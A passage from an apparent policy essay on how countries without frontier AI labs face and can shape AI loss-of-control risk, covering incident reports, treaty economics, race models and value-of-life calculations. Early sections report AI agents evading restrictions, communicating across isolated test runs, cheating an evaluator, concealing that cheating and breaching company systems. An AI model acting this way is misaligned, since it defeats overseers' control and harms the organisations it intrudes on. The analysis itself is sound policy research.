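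Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. This is probably sound advice, since criminals can deliberately use agents to do what OpenAI's agent did by accident. But it leaves potential victims paying for part of the protection against someone else's experiments. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the gap between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, attackers could have exploited a flaw like the one in the Medicare portal before Services Australia had opened the email.

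A government with fewer technicians would respond even more slowly. Australia could call in an electronic intelligence agency, penetration testers and a security centre staffed around the clock. It could also take the portal offline without interrupting anyone's treatment or pension. A health ministry that keeps its only patient register on one ageing server, maintained by one contractor, would face a harder choice after the same email, because shutting down the server would cut off access to the register. So a poorer country would probably take longer to respond than Australia did, though it would also have fewer online services for an agent to enter.

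### The Hugging Face breach and the UN Panel's brief

The breach that prompted OpenAI's review was more serious, but the victim, the technology company Hugging Face, detected it within days. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. An Australian agency missed a simpler intrusion by OpenAI's agents altogether. Two incidents are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that an organisation's technical staff matter more than its country's wealth.

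The immediate victims were both American companies. Latecomer countries could be harmed indirectly, because many of their researchers and firms use Hugging Face to download models that they can run without a foreign provider's ongoing permission. If a breach closed the platform for several weeks, a university in Accra might lose more of its access to AI than one in Boston, which could pay for alternatives.

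The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied the case in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September. The brief covers OpenAI's security training and tests between May and July, when agents evaded restrictions, communicated across test runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

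The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) offers two readings of these events. The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic security practice. The graver possibility is that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If the first reading explains everything, better isolation at a few American and Chinese companies would protect everyone else fairly cheaply. If the second is right, more capable agents might get round improved safeguards too, and other countries would have to rely more on their own defences. The facts fit both readings. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as finding simultaneous failures in isolation, credential handling,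 monitoring and response, which is ordinary negligence. But the agents also worked to conceal their cheating, which is evidence of more than negligence.

The Panel declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might occur. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable, and that stopping one incident does not mean more capable agents could be stopped. The brief establishes that agents can pursue goals their developers never set, at some scale and outside the laboratory, but it does not settle the dispute between sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents. People intervened to end every incident it describes, so for countries without frontier labs it is evidence about contained failures and only suggestive about severe ones.

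The Panel observes that one company's failure can harm other firms and other countries, and that nobody working alone sees enough of the incidents to recognise every new pattern. Both points apply directly to countries without frontier AI labs. The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The government of Peru or Kenya would have much less information.

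### Who would notice

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Even governments that have experts mainly see the test results developers choose to share. Most countries therefore depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

Detecting an intruder in a government website takes activity logs, monitoring software and someone who reads the alerts, not the specialists, computing power and developer cooperation needed to assess a frontier model. Australia had an AI safety institute, but testing models did not help an agency that had not noticed an intruder on its own server. Poor countries will not soon be able to assess frontier models, but many of them could build the capacity to detect intruders, which protects against human criminals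 as well as stray AI agents. Detection does less against harm that arrives through a foreign supplier, as in the CrowdStrike outage, when customers had to wait for a fix from the company that had caused the fault.

A shortage of monitoring also distorts the record of incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving misaligned agents, but the published figure isn't broken down by country. The known victims are mostly in rich, English-speaking countries, where parliaments and newspapers pursue these incidents. Some of the others may be in Indonesia or Senegal, where a notice sent to an unattended inbox could stay unread for much longer than 36 hours. The Panel says that evidence on the effects of AI in general comes disproportionately from high-income, English-language settings, so the absence of reported incidents in Africa is weak evidence that none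 occurred.

Testing has a similar bias. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. Its example is mobile-money fraud in East Africa carried out in a local language. That is misuse by people rather than an agent escaping control, but a developer that tests mainly in English is also likely to miss unintended behaviour in other languages.

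If low dependence protects a country and weak capacity endangers it, the countries hit hardest are those that have moved essential services online but lack the means to restore them. Costa Rica came close to this position in 2022, when a criminal group broke into government systems, including those of the finance ministry. The online tax service stayed down until June, and the president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica had moved its taxes online but was not rich enough to recover in days. In Kenya, a large share of everyday payments passes through mobile phones, and India has national digital identity and payment systems. Both have more to lose from a limited failure than Chad does, and probably more than countries of similar income that still use mostly cash. They would also recover faster than Chad because they have technical expertise that it lacks. Among latecomers, then, exposure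 to limited failures does not simply rise with poverty.

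## How much can a country without a frontier lab change the risk?

A country can have almost no say in whether humans lose control of AI, even though it could lose everything if they do. Kenya's government cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, and signing a treaty would not by itself make the developers there more careful. If signing has any downside, such a government is tempted to stay out and benefit from other countries' efforts to reduce the risk.

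### Free riding on other countries' caution

Suppose 100 countries without frontier labs are each deciding whether to sign a treaty limiting AI. On the invented figures used earlier, the treaty cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point if they all sign. Signing brings a country a benefit worth 0.1% of a year's income, but the limits cost it 0.5%, so it is better off by 0.4% if it stays out, whatever the others do. But each signature also brings the same benefit to every other country, including those that don't sign.

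If all 100 countries sign, each gains 10% of a year's income and pays 0.5%, a net gain of 9.5%. If none sign, every country forgoes that gain. Economists call this kind of safety a public good because the countries that pay for it cannot stop the others from benefiting.

Conditions in the treaty can change the result. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when 50 countries have signed, and costs its members nothing before then. The table gives one country's net gain as a percentage of a year's income.

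| Other countries that sign | No conditions: sign | No conditions: stay out | 50-signature rule: sign | 50-signature rule: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

Under the 50-signature rule, a country that expects exactly 49 others to sign has a strong reason to join, because its signature brings the treaty into force. The 51st country is again tempted to benefit from the treaty without signing it. So the likely result is 50 members and 50 free riders, or no treaty if each government expects too few others to sign. Raising the threshold to 100 would remove the free riders but give every country a veto.

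Penalties for outsiders are more reliable. If members' trade restrictions cost a non-member more than 0.4% of a year's income, it is better off joining whatever the others do. A reward of the same size for members would also work, and governments have used both in earlier treaties. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that access to frontier models could be the reward, but they leave open how to make that work. Someone also has to bear the cost of the restrictions or rewards, and each member may try to leave it to the others.

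The example overstates latecomers' influence by treating all signatures as equal. If the 100 countries together could cut the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, because the rest depended on the United States and China, signing would be worth 0.01% of a year's income to each country, against the same 0.5% cost. In practice, signing would cost many latecomers much less, since a country with no large data centres gives up little by promising not to train a frontier model. Such a country might sign readily, but its promise would barely reduce the risk, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence that a treaty works.

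### What latecomers control

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology. On that view, a country matters if someone could build or run a dangerous system there, and one such country outside a treaty could undermine it for everyone. Counting signatures may therefore be the wrong way to measure leverage.

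Abungu, Malonza and Adan of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether anyone builds dangerously misaligned AI. Their reasons concern data centres, the workers who rate models' answers, the programmers who adapt published models, and diplomacy. They state the conditions under which the technical reasons would hold, so readers can check how well the argument has aged.

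They argued that companies need very large data centres to train frontier models, and that governments can regulate the data centres on their territory. They pointed to India's 18 state-built supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world, and to plans by Amazon and Microsoft for more than a gigawatt of capacity each in India. They proposed that host governments require reports of large training runs, make private operators check who their customers are, and carry out random inspections.

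This has held up only in part. According to the UN Panel, everywhere outside the United States and China, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, accounts for only a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Abungu, Malonza and Adan conceded that companies seemed to prefer training near home, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4 in Iowa. They also thought a country like India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips. In January 2025, however, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, so India kept its access, but at Washington's discretion.

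A country that attracts a training run may not keep it, because a developer who dislikes Malaysia's inspections can rent capacity in Thailand. Governments have more control over machines already running on their territory. If a system escaped control and copied itself to a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian authorities would be the ones who could send someone to shut it down.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the preferred kind. Some of these people work in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, reportedly paid Kenyan workers $13 to $16 a day for such work. Abungu, Malonza and Adan proposed higher minimum wages, psychological support and heavier taxes on the contractors, partly to make highly capable models more expensive to build.

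Higher pay for raters may be right for the workers' own sake, but it gives their governments very little hold over catastrophic risk because the sums look far too small. If 10,000 raters worked 250 days a year at $16 a day, doubling their pay would cost $40 million a year. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal, projected that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Abungu, Malonza and Adan acknowledged that the leading companies might absorb the cost. They also call human feedback arguably the best method yet found for aligning models, so making it more expensive could backfire if a developer responded by using less of it. Developers have also come to rely more on automated feedback, including tasks whose answers a computer can check.

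The concern about programmers has held up better. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can adapt the model with far less computing power than it took to build. Abungu, Malonza and Adan feared that someone in India or Singapore could make a published model more dangerous. Their evidence was mixed. Researchers made the chatbot Vicuna by adapting a Meta model with 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, and it scored 92% of ChatGPT's quality in a test graded by GPT-4. More targeted tests suggested that such models had mostly learned to copy the stronger model's style, although richer training data helped.

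The claim depends on developers continuing to publish strong models, as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done. But the publisher's decision to release the weights matters most. Once they are public, a Singaporean rule requiring risk assessments does not bind programmers elsewhere. Singapore can usefully stop its own residents from adding to the danger, but it cannot undo the release.

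This kind of leverage should grow as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, which many governments and companies could afford. A treaty that could work at first without most countries that lack frontier labs would therefore need more of them to join each year.

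The diplomatic argument rests on past negotiations. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India led developing countries in insisting that rich countries take on stricter duties. The agreement says that developed countries should lead with economy-wide cuts, and only encourages the others to move towards them. In 2001 developing countries obtained a World Trade Organization declaration that made it easier for governments to override drug patents to protect public health. Poorer countries had real influence in both cases, but they mainly won more freedom for themselves within rules that already existed or that richer countries wanted. Red lines on loss of control would require poorer countries to restrain the countries that hold the technology.

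Abungu, Malonza and Adan acknowledge that the influence could work against safety. If governments come to believe that highly capable AI is crucial for development, they may push for weaker international rules and relax their own data and labour laws to attract developers. Latecomers have also not always taken part in writing the rules. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, but according to Schwab and colleagues none of them was African or from South or Southeast Asia. Latecomers can still shape international rules in 2026, but it is unclear whether they would tighten them.

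### Laws, markets and coalitions

Countries without a frontier lab can also pass their own laws. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, for provisions on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting practices and reporting incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do, but red lines against loss of control mostly concern the system. So these governments have used little of whatever leverage they have.

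The leverage of countries without a frontier lab depends partly on whether a rule in one market changes the model everywhere. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that it does, because a company can train one model, give European customers full documentation and tell everyone else much less. Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that signed the EU's code of practice would end up applying it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would be expensive. If Iradukunda is right, the EU has real leverage, but Chile would not gain the same power by copying the code, because a developer would lose less by leaving Chile than by leaving the EU.

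The policy analyst Anton Leicht is more pessimistic. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks that using middle powers' domestic laws to constrain frontier development always had marginal value and is now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic imperative. Leicht thinks these countries should focus on how people deploy AI.

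That is probably good advice for most of the harm AI does, but it doesn't fully cover loss of control. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare website was an internal OpenAI system that the company had not deployed anywhere, so Australian rules on deployment would not have applied to it.

Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that countries too weak to act alone form a coalition. They expect that without a coalition, a middle power may resort to the "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the winner of the AI race will respect its sovereignty. Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous AI research, members would respond together, starting with tighter export controls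 and going as far as complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This resembles the conditional treaty in the example above, since the threshold protects early members from taking on the treaty's burdens before enough others have joined, and the trade restrictions make it costly to stay out. On recent figures, the EU and India together would roughly meet both thresholds. All the countries of Africa together would fall a little short on population and very far short on GDP. A few large members would supply most of the coalition's leverage, and many small ones would have little effect on whether it succeeded.

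Leicht's doubts about binding Washington apply even more strongly here, because members would have to confront the country that supplies much of their cloud computing and, for many, their defence. Amadori and colleagues admit that their plan depends on timing. They say that once a superpower believed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was within reach, even complete economic isolation might not deter it, and more extreme measures would probably be necessary. A coalition that used force against an American or Chinese project would risk war with a nuclear power. One of the four co-authors, Andrea Miotti, has since argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. He may well be right, but a government could agree with him and still leave other countries to impose the sanctions.

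Countries without a frontier lab could also gain leverage by developing frontier AI themselves. The Oxford *Blueprint* proposes that "bridge powers" do this together, with the particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. A joint project would give its members knowledge and bargaining power, but it would also add a competitor to the race.

### Would trailing countries add risk by hurrying?

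*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating the model.

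The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Suppose the teams know one another's abilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The runner-up could win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). It will therefore cut corners unless

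s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader, to stay ahead, can afford a safety level of only Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 70%.

In this version of the model, a country in tenth place does not affect the risk. It raises the risk only if it becomes one of the top two and narrows the gap between them. Armstrong and colleagues report that extra teams can make the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. The model leaves out countries without a team, although a real disaster would harm them too.

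*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, extends the problem over time, with two states that gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period, they can either use it or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not gamble on using the technology early. A capable and very hostile laggard does, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the paper's example, the United States is developing a new weapon. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to build it first, but Russia might.

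The risk also depends on what countries know about each other. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), states that learn one another's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than private information in this model, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, so the models differ on transparency in general. In both models, a country with no hope of winning has little reason to take risks to win.

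In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They were individuals playing a simplified game, and a finance ministry deciding whether to fund a national AI programme faces different pressures. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that countries that are behind will give up as sensibly as they do in theory.

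Fear of losing control of AI may not restrain a country that is racing to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who would all suffer the same catastrophe whoever deployed the technology. A competitor that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same risk whether or not it waits, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. This is a harsher form of the free-riding problem. The result assumes that the risk is the same whoever deploys first. A country that trusted its own precautions more than its rival's would have a further reason to hurry.

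Together, the models suggest that most latecomers would add little risk by trying to catch up. Kenya or Chile is too far behind to make the leaders careless. The more likely exceptions are a hostile state with real technical ability or a well-funded alliance that nearly catches up, though a European or Canadian member of such an alliance would probably be less hostile to the United States than China is. But the models assume that every team knows how to make its AI safe and only has to choose to do so. A newcomer with few experienced testers could build something dangerous even without rushing.

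Countries that are behind in AI are limited in what they can ask of the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two. The leader shares its discoveries in exchange for restraint, so the other country must be able to pose a threat if it doesn't hold back. India might be able to do that, but Zambia could not, and would have to appeal to fairness or offer something else.

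### Would a deal between the United States and China be enough?

If the two frontier countries could deal with the risk by themselves, other countries' leverage would hardly matter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that would halt progress towards it.

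The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, because of the two powers' influence and because governments would come to understand the risk. If that weren't enough, the coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, or impose sanctions.

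They do not think restraint by the two powers would be enough. If the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A deal between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. These are rough estimates, but they explain why the draft treaty covers every country. Sixteen chips is a small cluster, the kind a university or a bank might own. The hosting claim, which is fairly weak in today's market, would become much stronger under this treaty, since inspectors would need every government's help to find the chips.

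Latecomers would have little control over the terms. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members, and others could join if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The ban on training would begin at a hundredth of the level that Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers, so it could stop companies in countries that have never had a frontier developer. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. If it did, and the last governments signed because of sanctions, that would be evidence of American and Chinese power, but little evidence of whether those governments thought their own interests were at stake.

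A two-power deal would also need each side to know whether the other had stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop, provided the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. When the firms cannot monitor each other properly, each holds out in the hope that the others will give way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews similar work in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A few latecomers, which have no frontier programmes to give up, could help with monitoring in ways that the United States and China would find difficult alone. Malaysia could let inspectors into data centres where either side might hide a training run, and the Netherlands could share records of the chipmaking machines that ASML sells.

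## Can it be rational for a poorer country to accept more risk?

A government might accept that advanced AI could kill everyone, accept the experts' odds, and still refuse to give up much growth to reduce the danger. One reason is that it can free ride on other countries' efforts. Another would apply even if its decision alone determined the outcome, because people who have little may reasonably take bigger risks to get more. A family in La Paz might ride an unsafe bus to a better job when a family in Zurich wouldn't, because the Bolivian family gains more from the job, even though it values life no less.

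In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates what risk of human extinction from AI would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth. His figures are for Americans, but the method can be applied to anyone.

### What a year of life is worth

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year for as long as people run it, but also carries a constant chance of killing everyone, perhaps 1% a year. Society chooses how many years to run it. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger come at once, and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

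Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly chance of extinction and c₀ for today's consumption. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and each survivor then consumes c₀e^(gT). The best T makes this expression as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is utility, a number for how good a year of life is at consumption c, and being dead counts as zero. Population size and the rate at which people discount the future multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

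One more year of running the AI adds utility worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It is best to stop when the two are equal, which means when

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left-hand side, v, is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones uses a typical American value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who may live another 40 years, or $250,000 a year. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and Americans should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already less than six, so they should never start.

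In the cases Jones considers, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption rises as people get richer. A richer person enjoys each year more, so they lose more by dying, and an extra dollar benefits them less. Jones therefore expects people in the poorest countries, and poor Americans, to be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards, though he gives no figures for them.

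How fast v rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and doubling consumption adds the same amount of utility at any income. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before, and utility never rises above a fixed limit.

The answer depends heavily on γ. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction and γ at 1, Jones finds it best to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With γ at 2, he finds it best to stop after four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction. He says he made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration.

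In a second version of the model, all the risk comes when AI is adopted, and consumption grows 2% a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 10%, it is rational to accept a risk of up to 35% with near-logarithmic utility, but only up to 4.9% if γ is 2. Even infinite consumption, delivered at once, would raise that 4.9% only to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling at that γ.

### Two countries and two curves

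Jones's model has a single population. To extend it, suppose that average consumption is 1 in the United States and 0.25 in a poorer country, which is about $10,000 a person on his figures. People in both have the same utility function, and death counts as zero. Two functions make an American life-year worth six years' consumption:

u = 6 + ln c  (logarithmic, γ = 1)

u = 7 − 1/c  (bounded, γ = 2)

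Suppose that AI will either permanently double everyone's consumption or kill everyone. A country should take the gamble if the chance of death, p, satisfies (1 − p) × u(2c) > u(c), so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − u(c)/u(2c). For the United States with logarithmic utility, that is 1 − 6/6.69, or 10.4%. For the poorer country with bounded utility, it is 1 − 3/5, or 40%.

A choice about red lines looks more like paying for insurance. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2%, and limits on AI would cut it to 1% but cost each country a share x of its annual consumption c. A country breaks even when 0.99 × u(c(1 − x)) = 0.98 × u(c). The table gives the results.

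| | United States, logarithmic | Poorer country, logarithmic | United States, bounded | Poorer country, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a year of life | 6 | 4.61 | 6 | 3 |
| Value of a life-year, in years of own consumption | 6 | 4.61 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Highest risk worth taking to double consumption | 10.4% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 40% |
| Consumption worth giving up to cut the risk from 2% to 1% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 0.75% |

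With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption adds 0.69 to anyone's utility. The poorer country accepts slightly more risk only because it has a little less to lose, with a utility of 4.61 compared with 6 in the United States. With bounded utility, doubling consumption adds 2 in the poorer country, which is two thirds of people's current utility there, but only 0.5 in the United States, or a twelfth.

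The last row is nearly proportional to v, the value of a life-year, because removing one percentage point of risk is worth about 1% of v. Bounded utility lowers v in the poorer country because a year of life there provides half as much utility as in the US, and giving up 1% of consumption reduces utility four times as much. As a share of consumption, the insurance is therefore worth about an eighth as much there as in the US.

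The countries differ in a similar way on Jones's original question of how long to run the AI. Both should stop at the same level of consumption, but the poorer country starts further from it. With bounded utility and a 1% yearly risk, the United States would choose to run the AI for four and a half years, and the poorer country for about 18 years, with a 17% chance of extinction. At a 2% yearly risk, the United States would never start, but the poorer country would still choose about 12 years (about four with logarithmic utility). The two countries cannot both get the level of risk they prefer, since an extinction would kill both populations. The poorer country's greater willingness to accept risk should fade as its income rises, so a position that suits it today may not suit it in twenty years.

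These figures also leave out growth that would happen without advanced AI. Including it, as Houlden (2024) does in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If people in the poorer country have 40 years left to live and their consumption will double after 20 years anyway, AI brings the doubling forward by 20 years. The acceptable risk then falls by half, to 20% with bounded utility and 6.5% with logarithmic utility. A country that is already growing quickly, as Vietnam has been for decades, has less reason to accept the risk than one whose economy has stalled.

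### What people pay for safety

Evidence on how people trade money for safety can help choose between the curves. Economists summarise it as the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) gives the example of someone who would pay $600 to lower this year's risk by one in 10,000, which implies a VSL of $6 million. Many estimates come from the higher pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and others come from surveys.

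*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates that the average value of a statistical life (VSL) is $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income ones, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income ones and $6.4 million in high-income ones. The richest group's VSL is 60 times the poorest group's, but their incomes also differ greatly. At a VSL of $107,000, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $1,070. That is more than a year's income in a low-income country, which the World Bank defined at the time as one with national income below roughly $1,000 a person. An American with a VSL of $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid the same risk, which is also more than a year's income. Relative to income, the two may therefore value safety about equally.

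The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If it is 1, people at every income would give up the same share of their income for the same protection. If it is higher, poorer people would give up a smaller share. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, use surveys to estimate an elasticity of about 1.0 for lower-income countries. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, report that recent reviews generally recommend between 1.0 and 1.2 for these countries.

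Each utility function also implies an elasticity for how the value of a life-year changes with consumption. A life-year in the poorer country is worth 0.25 × 4.61 = 1.15 years of American consumption on the logarithmic curve and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 on the bounded one, compared with 6 for an American. Since consumption differs fourfold, the implied elasticities are about 1.2 and 2.5. The first is at the top of the recommended range, and the second is far above it. On this evidence, 13.1% and 4.6% are the more believable figures for the poorer country, and 40% and 0.75% are probably wrong.

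The bounded curve also gives implausible results at low incomes. Hammitt and Robinson compare the United States, with an income of $46,000 a person in 2007 and a VSL of $6.3 million, with Sub-Saharan Africa, where income was $1,900. If the VSL did not depend on income, people there would pay $630, a third of a year's income, to lower their risk of dying by one in 10,000, which is hard to believe. For Sub-Saharan Africa, their formula gives a VSL of about $260,000 with an income elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 2, it gives about $10,700, which is less than six years' income for someone who can expect to live for decades. They conclude that estimates should not fall below a person's future income or consumption.

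On the bounded curve, a life-year in the poorer country is worth only three quarters of a year's consumption, which breaks the same rule. Jones notes this problem, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that people would surely give up a year's consumption for a year of life. The curve also implies that life is worse than death when consumption is below a seventh of the American level, or roughly $5,700 a person. Well over a billion people live on less than that, and few of them would say that of their own lives.

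Logarithmic utility also has a weakness at the other end of the scale. It implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. He also points out that much of macroeconomics uses γ above 1. A utility function that curved more sharply among the rich than among the poor would avoid both absurdities, but Masterman and Viscusi estimate an elasticity of about 0.55 among affluent countries. In Jones's formula the elasticity is always higher than γ, so a γ of 1 or more cannot produce that estimate.

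The data for poor countries are also thin. Robinson and colleagues searched for studies in 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income in the previous 20 years and found 26, several with significant limitations. For most of these countries, analysts take an American or European figure and scale it down using an assumed income elasticity, so a table of VSLs by income partly reflects that assumption. The estimates concern small risks to individuals, such as accidents at work, and people may think differently about a risk that would kill their children and neighbours too.

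### Poverty and indifference

A lower value of a statistical life (VSL) doesn't necessarily mean that people in poor countries care less about dying. The VSL reflects how people divide their budgets, and people with little money spend most of it on food and rent. Robinson and colleagues stress that the VSL is not the value that a person, society or government places on preventing a certain death.

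In the two-country example, most of the gap in the money value of a life-year comes from the difference in budgets. On the bounded curve, an American life-year is worth 32 times as much money as one in the poorer country but has only twice the utility. The other factor of 16 comes from the greater utility of an extra dollar to the poorer person. On the logarithmic curve, the gap in money is about fivefold, and the same effect accounts for a factor of four. Adding up VSLs across countries would make one death in a high-income country count for as much as 60 in low-income ones. VSLs help predict how a country would spend its own money, but they don't show whose deaths matter more.

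A poorer country can want limits on AI and still refuse to pay for them. Suppose the limits cost every country 2% of its consumption and cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. On the bounded curve, the poorer country should refuse, because the protection is worth only 0.75% of its consumption. Covering the difference would take 1.25% of a poorer person's consumption, or about 0.3% of an American's. Even if each American had to compensate four poorer people, the United States would pay about 3.3% of its consumption, including its own 2%, for protection worth 5.7% to it. On the logarithmic curve, the poorer country should accept without compensation, because the protection is worth 4.6% of its consumption.

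### How much to spend on making AI safer

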